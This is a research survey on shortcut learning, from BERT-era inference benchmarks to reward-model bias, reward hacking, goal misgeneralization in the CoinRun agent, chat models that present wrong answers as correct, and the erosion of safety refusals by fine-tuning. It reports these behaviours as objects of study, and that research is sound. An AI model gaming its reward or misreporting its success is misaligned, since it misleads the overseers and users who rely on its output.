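The training data contained milder versions of some of the same preferences. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. These imbalances are about as large as the one Niven and Kao found for "not". The reward models then exaggerated them. Across the five features in the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the model's choice and −0.12 with people's.

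Efforts to remove a bias may also reverse it. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues gave five reward models pairs of answers to school math problems, one right and one wrong, both averaging under 200 words. Then they replaced the right answer with a padded version of about 480 words. An unbiased reward model would choose the right answer equally often in both cases. One older model, built on a relative of BERT called DeBERTa, did no better than chance with the short right answers but chose the padded ones at a high rate. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

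As in the BERT-era cases, the cause seems to be that a surface feature appears with the preferred label somewhat more often than not, and the model relies on it too much. The best evidence is that changing the training data reduces the bias. When Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost, the average gap between the models' and people's preference for these features fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

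By the standard used here, length bias in reward models is an extension of the earlier work rather than a rediscovery, because the later researchers knew that work. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) explains that its cues, such as exclamation marks and bold text, were chosen partly because earlier language-understanding models were known to exploit cues of this kind. Bharadwaj and colleagues took their remedy from BERT-era text classification, and one of them, Nitish Joshi, had co-written a 2022 paper on when that remedy fails. A reader of Gururangan and colleagues could have predicted that rankings by hurried annotators would contain stylistic cues and that reward models would learn them, but probably not which styles the annotators would prefer.

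The newer problem is harder because a longer answer is sometimes better because of its extra content, so researchers can't simply treat length as irrelevant. In an inference question, by contrast, the right answer doesn't depend on whether the hypothesis contains "not".

### When training can produce the cue

A biased classifier makes mistakes only when the cue appears in its input, but a chat model trained with a biased reward model learns to produce the cue, as in the invented example of replies that mention Monday.

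This effect can be strong even when the bias in the reward is small. Suppose the starting model gives an answer probability *p*, the reward model gives it score *r*, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. After ideal training, the probability of the answer is proportional to *p* × e^(*r*/β). If two equally good answers start out equally likely, but the longer one scores 0.1 higher, then with β at 0.02 the trained model would write the longer answer e^5, or about 148, times as often. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, but it moves in that direction. In a classifier, a bias this small would matter only when the two labels were nearly tied.

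Removing the cue from the reward doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with that value of β to train a Llama model with 3 billion weights, and subtracted points for every token it wrote. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Training without the penalty left both accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the shift.

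Lamparth and colleagues explain this as a switch from one cue to another. Hedging takes extra words, and reward models already tend to give it lower scores, so a model under pressure to be brief will sound more certain. The rise in confidence fits this explanation, but it is much smaller than the loss of accuracy. Some of that loss may have a simpler cause, such as shorter answers leaving less room to work out the facts.

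The switch from one cue to another has a BERT-era precedent. Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would turn the word into a sign of the other two labels. Lamparth and colleagues cite several studies in which suppressing one cue made a supervised model depend on another. They extend this work by describing what happens when a model keeps generating new text during training and can find whichever cue is still rewarded.

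### An agent that learned to run right

Reinforcement learning can lead to the same kind of mistake even when the reward is correct. In goal misgeneralization, a trained system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

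In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels. A program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.5%, because the coin was often in its way. The trained agent could easily have gained this small advantage by being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also checked what the agent had learned instead. "Run right" and "run to the wall" both fit the training levels, so they built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Its critic, the part that estimates future reward and guides training, had learned a different cue. It gave its highest estimates near the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them.

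The remedy was much the same as for HANS. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomization helped further. This is good evidence that the two failures share a cause, since in both cases the training data hardly ever separated the cue from the real task. An imperfect cue can also mislead a model. In a maze game, the agent still used location as a guide even though its target, a piece of cheese, had moved around within a small region during training.

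In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the phenomenon as a special case of known problems, including spurious correlations and underspecification. Langosco and colleagues likewise compare it to supervised models that use unreliable features, and cite the literature on such shortcuts. That literature supplied much of the explanation, but the worry came from people concerned about advanced AI, who had been discussing since at least 2016 whether a trained system might pursue something other than its training objective. They often drew an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but left them wanting food and love.

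Both papers argue that competence makes this failure more serious than ordinary errors. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that always used a wrong order, the agent still followed it and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, although its observations showed that it was losing points. BERT had already done far worse than guessing on HANS, because it applied the wrong rule consistently. The new element is that an agent carries out a whole sequence of actions, so its skill at avoiding obstacles helps it get to the wrong place.

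Shah and colleagues found a similar mistake in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights that had not been fine-tuned. They gave it ten worked examples of sums with two unknown values, in which the computer asks for each value before answering. Given the sum 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" They were less sure how to explain a case more relevant to safety, in which one of Ouyang and colleagues' models gave advice on shoplifting. Its training may have contained few harmful requests. But OpenAI had told its contractors to put helpfulness first when ranking answers, so the contractors may have rewarded such advice.

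The coin experiment is still a common illustration in safety writing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, uses it to show that a correct reward doesn't guarantee the intended goal. The experiment does show this, but it provides little evidence of how often such failures happen, since the researchers designed the game to produce one.

### How well the older remedies work now

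**Balanced data** works best when researchers know the cue and it is irrelevant, like the coin's position. Results for reward models are mixed. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, the models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. For list formatting, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already scored lists about as favorably as people did and the extra data overcorrected them. It also rose for excessive agreement with the user, from 40.6% to 44.4%.

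Anticipating every cue is also hard. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to search for the missing cases automatically, by concentrating training on levels where the agent has high regret. Regret is the difference between the most reward the agent could have gotten in a level and the reward it got. An agent that runs past a moved coin has high regret, so this training should find and use such levels. In simple grid worlds, it made agents more robust than ordinary training on randomized levels did, though not in every case.

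Fein and colleagues tried changing the reward model instead of its data. They found a direction in its internal activations that separates long answers from short ones, and removed it. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a related technique on a text classifier in 2020. Removing the length direction lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 in the DeBERTa model. Averaged over the five models, accuracy on a general test of reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method didn't work for agreement with the user, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

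Partial-input baselines are still useful for checking datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the hypothesis-only test on inference examples written by language models and found that labels could again be predicted without the premise. Classifiers trained on one language model's examples did much better on another model's examples than on human-written ones, so different models seem to produce similar cues. Replacing crowd workers with a language model doesn't get rid of accidental cues.

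Researchers also turned these baselines into training methods. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) trained a model so that a hypothesis-only classifier could no longer predict the label from the model's internal representation of the hypothesis. *HypoNLI* (2020) tested a similar approach and also tried discarding some biased examples. A third method gives less weight to examples that the hypothesis-only classifier can easily label. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that this method raised accuracy on SNLI by 0.2 points. A small gain is unsurprising, because the same cues help a model answer SNLI's test questions.

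The nearest equivalent for reward models is harder to interpret. In *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025), reward models trained on only the first 40% or 50% of each answer did about as well as those trained on whole answers. This may be because the models judge by superficial features of the opening, or because the first half of an answer often shows how good the rest will be. The original test avoids this ambiguity, since no one can tell from a hypothesis alone whether it follows from its premise. Hiding the user's question and keeping the whole answer would match that test more closely.

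**Contrast tests**, which use cases where the cue and the right answer conflict, have carried over most directly. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses three of them, including a new set of 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the answer that was shorter or had less formatting. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) came close to repeating Niven and Kao's result with models that judge answers to questions about images. These judges tend to choose whichever answer contains more information. The more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the original pairs, and the judges scored above 65%. When the researchers balanced the data so that it was wrong in half the pairs, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge that always chose the more informative answer without looking at the image would have scored 68% on the original data and 50% on the balanced data.

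These tests are less reliable for showing that a repaired reward model is safe to train with. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a bias that is gone from one that has moved to another cue, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. The outcome also depends on which answers the chat model will write during training, which the fixed set doesn't show. They recommend training a chat model against the repaired reward model, or at least using it to pick the best of many answers, and then checking the results for changes in length, confidence and agreement with the user. For the 30 published repairs they reviewed, the reported results were never enough to rule out that the bias had moved to another cue. Twelve of the repairs were shown to improve answers after training or selection, but without any measurement of whether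 other cues had become more common.

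## Equal test scores and different behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

The first HANS results showed that a BERT model could score 84% on familiar inference questions and still treat shared words as proof of entailment. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT in the same way to test whether they would all make the same mistakes.

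### One hundred copies of BERT

All 100 models started from the same pretrained BERT-Base weights and trained on MultiNLI for three epochs. They differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

On MultiNLI's own development questions, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, so none of the runs had failed. The models also tended to make the same mistakes. On average, two models chose the same label for 93.1% of the questions. If models with this accuracy made mistakes independently, they would agree on at most about 73%. Of the 9,815 questions, all 100 models got 6,526 right and all 100 got 526 wrong. Some of those 526 probably have the wrong label in the dataset.

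On HANS, the models were far less alike. The differences were largest on questions where the hypothesis reuses words from the premise but doesn't follow from it. Guessing would score 50% on each type:

| Type | Premise and hypothesis (invented examples) | Lowest | Highest | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject and object swapped | "The nurse thanked the pilot" / "The pilot thanked the nurse" | 0% | 66% | 19% |
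| Prepositional phrase | "The cook near the pilot saw the nurse" / "The nurse saw the pilot" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | "The cook called the nurse who the pilot saw" / "The nurse called the pilot" | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | "The cook saw the nurse and the pilot" / "The nurse saw the pilot" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | "The nurse was thanked by the pilot" / "The nurse thanked the pilot" | 0% | 4% | 1% |

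The original HANS paper reported 0% accuracy on swapped subjects and objects, which turned out to be the bottom of a wide range. Its main conclusion still holds, because the average model was below chance on every type, though only slightly on conjunctions. But a researcher who tested only one model could have concluded either that BERT ignores word order completely or that it usually gets simple cases right.

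McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many local minima, settings of the weights that no small change can improve. If several fit the training data equally well, which one a run reaches depends on chance. They also guessed that the models would have varied even more if each had been pretrained separately.

Researchers had already seen similar variation on artificial tasks. In 2018, Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks to replace symbols. All of them scored above 99% on familiar inputs, but their scores on one unfamiliar set ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%. But the designers of such tasks had deliberately left certain kinds of examples out of the training data, whereas MultiNLI is ordinary English text that nobody had designed to be ambiguous.

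### Two regions of the loss surface

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for the separate minima in the same 100 models. If every possible setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height, each trained model lies in a valley. To check whether two models share a valley, they moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measured the loss along the way. A rise in the middle means a ridge separates the two models.

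The five best models on the overlap questions had no large ridges between them, and neither did the five worst, but the loss usually rose between a good model and a bad one. Juneja and colleagues used the height of these ridges to divide all 100 models into groups of 12 and 88. The smaller group averaged 9.6% on the overlap questions and the larger one 30.1%, but their MultiNLI averages were close, at 83.9% and 84.4%.

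The larger group's 30.1% is still below chance, so its models had not simply learned the right rule. They were more likely than the smaller group's to wrongly apply HANS's constituent heuristic, which requires recognizing clauses. The smaller group seemed to treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words.

More training probably wouldn't have improved the worst models. Juneja and colleagues followed a second set of BERT models as they learned to recognize duplicate questions. Some models near the border between two groups moved to the better one, but those near the center of the worse group settled more firmly there.

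Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, traced the difference to the last layers. They joined the early layers of one MultiNLI model to the later layers of another. Accuracy barely dropped when the join was early in the network. When the first model supplied more than about three-quarters of the layers, accuracy dropped if one model was good on HANS and the other bad, but hardly changed if both were good or both were bad.

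Both methods detect the difference using only familiar data, so researchers don't have to guess the shortcut in advance. But they still needed HANS to learn what the difference meant.

The two valleys also explain only part of the variation. Within the larger group, scores on the overlap questions had a standard deviation of 11 points, and the group averages and sizes imply that the split accounts for a little under a third of the total variance. RoBERTa models formed no clear groups and did better on HANS. BERT's groups also mostly disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the output layer by itself before the rest of the network. So training can lead to several different solutions, which need not fall into two clear groups.

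### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave a general account of such results. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different models whose average loss on new examples from the same source as the training data is close to the lowest possible. An in-distribution test can't distinguish these models, so details such as the seed determine which one the developer gets.

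The invented complaint letters from earlier can illustrate this. Suppose that every urgent letter in the training data mentions both an injury and Monday, and no other letter mentions either. Only the injury makes a letter urgent. Let *a* be +1 if a letter mentions an injury and −1 if it doesn't, and let *m* be the same for Monday. A simple classifier gives each letter the score *ua* + *vm*, where *u* and *v* are weights, and labels the letter urgent if the score is positive.

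In the training data, *a* and *m* always match, so the loss on every letter is ln(1 + e^−(*u* + *v*)), which depends only on the sum of the weights. A classifier with *u* = 4 and *v* = 0 uses only the injury, one with *u* = 0 and *v* = 4 uses only Monday, and both have a loss of 0.018. They will also do equally well on any new letters from the same source.

A stress test uses letters that mention an injury or Monday but not both. The first classifier gets all of them right and the second gets all of them wrong. More generally, a classifier passes if *u* is greater than *v* and fails if *u* is smaller. The two weights always have the same gradient, so training moves them by the same amount and whichever starts out larger stays larger. About half of all seeds therefore produce a classifier that fails the stress test.

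Adding a few letters in which the cues conflict fixes this. If they make up 1% of the training data, the Monday classifier's average loss rises to 0.058, while the other's stays at 0.018. Training then favors the right rule, much as placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels helped the CoinRun agent.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a structural conflict between training and use. If the staff who labeled the letters sometimes marked a Monday letter as urgent when it mentioned no injury, the Monday rule would fit the training data better than the right rule. With enough training, the model would then learn the Monday rule from every seed. They give the real example of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, so ignoring them would have lowered the classifier's test score.

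Across repeated training runs, a structural conflict should give every model the same fault, while underspecification lets the faults vary. Variation is therefore good evidence of underspecification, but a uniform failure doesn't prove a conflict. Nearly all of the 100 BERT models failed on passives, yet training on HANS-style examples had corrected most such errors without lowering MultiNLI accuracy. The original training data was compatible with a better model, but something common to all the runs, perhaps BERT's pretraining, kept the runs from producing it.

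D'Amour and colleagues show that underspecification can occur without a neural network. Their example is a standard epidemic model in which each infected person initially infects β others per day and stays infectious for *D* days. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/*D*. This rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and when β = 1.2 and *D* = 1, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, compared with about 1.5% in the second.

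### Repeating the pretraining as well

D'Amour and colleagues also tested the guess about pretraining. They pretrained BERT-Large from scratch with five seeds. For each task, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model with 20 more seeds, giving 100 fine-tuned models. On MultiNLI, accuracy on familiar kinds of text ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4%. Results on HANS and a set of other stress tests varied much more, and they differed systematically between the five pretrained models. With only five pretrained models, it is hard to say exactly how much pretraining adds to the variation.

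MultiNLI accuracy poorly predicted how well a model handled unfamiliar inputs. Its rank correlation with HANS accuracy was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking. The stress tests with spelling errors were a partial exception, with a correlation of about 0.4. Accuracy on one stress test also did little to predict accuracy on the others, so a developer couldn't assume that a model was sound in general because it passed a single test.

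Models trained with different seeds also differed in how strongly they associated occupations with gender. In one task, BERT rated how similar two sentences are, and the researchers checked whether it rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to a sentence about a man or a woman. They repeated this for other occupations. Depending on the seeds, the correlation between these preferences and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. The models' scores on the task ranged from 0.87 to 0.90 and were only weakly related to how much they relied on gender. A model could therefore do the task well without a strong gender association, but the training did not ensure this.

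D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in image recognition, medical imaging and the prediction of kidney injury. They recommended stress tests designed for each use, and extra criteria for choosing among models that score equally on the ordinary test. These criteria need not lower the test score, because the better model is already among those models. They were more doubtful about averaging many models, since some of them may have learned the wrong rule.

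### Reward models under optimization

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for the same problem in reward models, using almost the same design. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, with five seeds at each of three sizes. They then fine-tuned each copy as a reward model five times for each of three tasks, which gave them 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually accurate summaries.

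The 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, 3 billion weights, they averaged 71.4% on the Reddit summaries and 69.2% on the assistant's answers, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

The differences appeared when Eisenstein and colleagues used the models to improve answers. In best-of-*n* selection, a chat model writes *n* answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. With 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different ones more than half the time. Other reward models also scored the winning answer lower than the model that had picked it, and the drop was larger for those with a different pretraining seed. Larger models didn't close this gap.

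Training the chat model with reinforcement learning on one reward model's scores made the reward models' rankings of its answers less similar, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak. During training, the chat model produced unfamiliar answers and moved toward those that its own reward model overrated, whereas researchers in the BERT experiments had to write the unfamiliar questions themselves.

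Two later papers support different parts of this result. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of pretrained models, favor systematically different values. The difference remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled the source and amount of preference data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) shows that reward models can disagree even when they share a pretrained model. The researchers built ten reward models on the same frozen Gemma network, using the same data and training only the small scoring part of each model separately. The ten models' scores for the same answer had an average variance above 4, which constant offsets between the models didn't explain. It is hard to judge how often the models would have chosen different answers without knowing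 how far apart the scores of good and bad answers were.

### What averaging can't remove

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel out some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models, using a larger reward model as the judge. On Reddit summaries, the judge preferred the answer chosen by a single reward model to the starting model's answer 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and to 90% with one whose members had different pretraining seeds.

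That judge was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's mistakes. A separate language model, which wasn't trained on that data, also rated the ensembles above single reward models on both tasks it judged. In best-of-*n* selection, however, its ratings showed a significant advantage for different pretraining seeds only on the summaries.

Ensembles of reward models didn't stop reward hacking, in which the model being trained gets high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and lists were no more common among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Summaries from models trained for accuracy became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left less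 to get wrong. In each case, all the reward models in the ensemble had the same error, so averaging their scores didn't remove it.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out why. Suppose each of *J* reward models gives an answer a score equal to its true quality, plus an error *c* that they all share, plus an independent error *e* of its own. Then

- variance of the average score's error = Var(*c*) + Var(*e*)/*J*
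- expected disagreement between the models = Var(*e*) × (*J* − 1)/*J*

Adding models shrinks only the second part of the first formula, and the shared error doesn't appear in the second formula. If both variances are 1, the average score's error has a variance of 2 with one model, 1.2 with five and 1.01 with 100.

Afrin and Shihab also give an upper limit on how much the winner of a best-of-*K* selection is overrated on average. If the errors follow a bell curve with variance *V*, the limit is √(2*V* ln *K*). For the best of 16 answers, the limit is 3.3 with one model, 2.6 with five and still 2.4 with 100.

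They prove that the scores alone can't reveal the shared error, however many models there are. If every reward model overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as if lists really were one point better. Only outside evidence, such as human ratings, can distinguish the two cases. The uniform failure on passives is a BERT-era example of the same problem. Comparing the 100 models with one another would have suggested that they handled passives reliably, and only correctly labeled questions could show that they consistently got passives wrong.

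### A result that researchers carried forward

Eisenstein and colleagues describe their finding as a case of underspecification and cite D'Amour and colleagues for the idea. Jacob Eisenstein, Alexander D'Amour and Katherine Heller co-wrote both the reward-model paper, which has 12 authors, and the earlier paper, which has 40. Eisenstein and D'Amour had also worked with Tal Linzen, a co-author of both HANS papers, on MultiBERTs, a 2021 release of BERT models pretrained with different seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues cite that release as a precedent for publishing their own 15 pretrained models.

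The reward-model result is therefore an extension of the earlier work, with the same effect and the same cause, and some of the same people knowingly applied that work to a new kind of model. A reader of D'Amour and colleagues could have predicted that equally accurate reward models would disagree on unfamiliar answers and that the pretraining seed would matter. The newer part is what happens when a chat model keeps searching for answers that one reward model overrates.

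### Behavior that the reward leaves open

Chat models can be underspecified in another way that BERT classifiers hardly could be. An ordinary test checks a classifier's entire output, but much of a chat model's answer to a problem may have no effect on the reward.

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied one such behavior. The model had to reach a target with a calculation that used each of four given numbers once. They first fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on examples that included admissions of failure. They then ran reinforcement learning with 20 seeds, rewarding only correct solutions.

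The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. The standard deviation was 4.8 points for the share solved and 18.9 for the share admitted. In 9% to 28% of all failures, depending on the run, the model presented its wrong answer as correct. Some of the other failures ended without comment.

Very small changes could produce such differences. Feng and colleagues kept the seed fixed and changed only how the computer split up its calculations, which altered how numbers were rounded. Across six versions, the admission rate ranged from 19% to 85%. Repeating a run with identical settings gave the same result. In another type of test, they saved a model halfway through reinforcement learning and continued training from that point ten times with different random choices. In the most variable of eight such tests, the final rates ranged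 from 11% to 88%.

An experiment with a harmless phrase resembles the one with invented letters. Feng and colleagues put "Thanks for the question" into some of the training answers, with nothing in the prompts to indicate when to use it. After reinforcement learning, models used it anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time. When a marker in each prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 final models followed the rule perfectly. The instability therefore depended on how clearly the training specified when to do something, and had little to do with admitting failure as such.

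Feng and colleagues cite D'Amour and colleagues and call their own result a form of underspecification, so their work is another extension. It matches the BERT experiments less closely, however, because the inputs were of a familiar kind and the models' main scores differed by 15 points rather than about one.

As a remedy, they tested a penalty for drifting from the starting model, applied only to answers that were properly formatted but wrong. It cut the standard deviation of the admission rate from 18.9 to 8.9 points. Part of this reduction came from slower learning, since models trained without the penalty had a standard deviation of 13.9 points at the stage when they solved about as many problems. In a model with 7 billion weights, the penalty cut the standard deviation from 28 to 9 points. The penalty made the smaller model solve fewer problems and the larger one slightly more. Such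 a penalty preserves the starting model's behaviour, so it helps only if that model already admits its failures.

It is unclear how common the problem is in deployed chat models. Smaller experiments with two other model families, Gemma and Phi, didn't show the same large spread. Feng and colleagues also ran eight training runs on a 32-billion-weight model, the largest they tested. Admission rates varied widely across the runs, but the share of problems solved also varied, from 30% to 62%. The instability can therefore occur in a larger model, but this experiment doesn't show that admissions are less stable than the skill being trained.

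## Forgetting what earlier training taught

The penalty that Feng and colleagues tested keeps a model close to its starting point. Researchers have looked for ways to do this since the late 1980s, when experiments showed how quickly a neural network can lose old knowledge while learning something new.

### Why new learning overwrites old

In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the 17 single-digit addition problems that include a 1, then trained it on the 17 that include a 2. The network learned the second set easily, but after a single pass through it, the network could no longer answer the old problems properly. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets, got worse at first. People also forget part of an old list when they learn a new one, but they forget much less.

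The network forgot because the old and new sums used the same weights. Suppose a network has three weights, *a*, *b* and *c*. Its answer to an old question is *a* + *b*, its answer to a new question is *b* + *c*, and both answers should be 1. After it learns the old question, the weights are 1, 0 and 0. Training on the new question alone raises *b* and *c* equally, because they have the same effect on the new answer, and stops when both reach 0.5. This makes the new answer right but raises the old one to 1.5. Raising only *c* would have made both answers right, but the loss on the new question is the same for either solution.

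### Replay, elastic weight consolidation and Mixout

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes some old examples into the new training data. Training on both questions together would move the three weights to about 0.67, 0.33 and 0.67, which would answer both correctly. But replay requires the old data, and companies that release a chat model rarely release all of its training data.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, replaced the old data with a record of which weights mattered most. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss:

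total loss = new-task loss + (λ/2) × Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ,old is its value after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *F*ᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the old task's answers are to that weight. Researchers estimate it by squaring the gradient of each answer's log-probability and averaging over the old task's examples.

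Suppose *b* is important to the old answers, with *F* = 10, and *c* is unimportant, with *F* = 0.1. Let λ be 1 and the new-task loss be half the squared error. Plain training raises both weights by 0.5. The penalty for those changes would be 1.25 for *b* but only 0.0125 for *c*. Minimizing the total loss, with the penalty included, raises *b* by 0.009 and *c* by 0.90. The new answer is then 0.91, a little short of its target, and the old answer is 1.009 instead of the 1.5 that plain training produces.

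The method scores each weight separately, so it penalizes changes even when their effects cancel out. If *a* fell by as much as *b* rose, the old answer would stay at exactly 1, but the method would still penalize both changes.

Lee, Cho and Kang (2020) designed *Mixout* for fine-tuning BERT. At each training step, every weight has a probability *p* of being temporarily reset to its pretrained value. The method adjusts the weights that aren't reset so that each weight's average value stays the same. If a weight was 0 after pretraining and is now 0.5, then with *p* = 0.1 the network uses 0 a tenth of the time and 0.556 the rest of the time. A solution that needs many weights to be far from their pretrained values performs badly under these resets, so training favors solutions closer to the pretrained weights. Unlike elastic weight consolidation, Mixout treats all weights as equally important.

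Lee and colleagues hoped Mixout would make BERT's fine-tuning more stable. Mosbach and colleagues later showed that forgetting did not cause the failed runs. Du and Nguyen tested Mixout with the corrected Adam and got mixed results. On CoLA, it raised the average score from 64.5 to 67.1 and cut the standard deviation from 5.5 to 1.9 points. On RTE, it left the average almost unchanged and made the scores vary more.

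### Better on familiar data, worse elsewhere

Fine-tuning can also do damage when the new task doesn't conflict with anything the model knows. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning every weight of pretrained image models with training only a new output layer. Across ten datasets, full fine-tuning was on average about 2 percentage points more accurate in-distribution and about 7 points less accurate out-of-distribution.

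Their explanation starts with the new output layer, which is untrained at first. Suppose a pretrained network detects a useful feature in familiar images through a weight *f* and in unfamiliar ones through a weight *u*, and both weights are 1. A new output weight *v* starts at 0. The output is *v* × *f* for familiar images and *v* × *u* for unfamiliar ones, and should be 1 for both. If only *v* can change, it rises to 1 and both outputs are right. In full fine-tuning on familiar images, *v* and *f* rise together until their product is 1, which happens when *v* is about 0.79 and *f* about 1.27. No training image uses *u*, so it stays at 1. But *v* has been fitted to the larger *f*, so the output for unfamiliar images is only about 0.79.

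The remedy is to train the output layer first and the whole network afterwards. By then the output layer is roughly right, so the other weights need less adjustment. On average, this beat ordinary full fine-tuning by about 1 point in-distribution and 10 points out-of-distribution. Training the output layer first also mostly removed the split between the two groups of BERT models that Juneja and colleagues had found.

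Fine-tuning a chat model adds no new output layer, so this exact mechanism can't explain what happens to its safety training. It could affect reward models, which do get a new output layer. Still, if a chat model is fine-tuned on recipes, a request for help with a crime is unlike its fine-tuning data, so good results on recipes could hide damage to its refusals.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

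Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported this kind of damage in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned two chat models, one from Meta and one from OpenAI, and checked how often each complied with harmful requests. Training on harmful examples removed most of the models' refusals. More surprisingly, training on ordinary instruction datasets with no harmful content also weakened refusals, though less.

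Qi and colleagues themselves compared the loss of safety to catastrophic forgetting, as *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) points out, so their harmless-data result extends the older research rather than rediscovering it. The order of training also gives the forgetting explanation some support. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) cites a two-stage experiment in which a model lost more safety when its safety training came before the other task than when it came after.

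In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why refusals are so fragile. They compared chat models with their pretrained versions and found that, in answers to harmful requests, safety training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens. Even a pretrained model would often continue a refusal when given its opening words. If safety training mainly affects those first tokens, later fine-tuning can undo it by changing only their probabilities.

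Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found evidence for this in models that had lost their refusals. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 10,000 extra safety examples, after which it refused every harmful request in their test. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then made it comply with 59.6% of them. When they started its answers with a phrase like "I'm sorry", compliance fell to 2.1%. In a version trained on only 256 extra safety examples, compliance fell less, from 85.7% to 34.9%. A few opening words can't teach a model which requests are dangerous, so the model must have kept some of its safety training.

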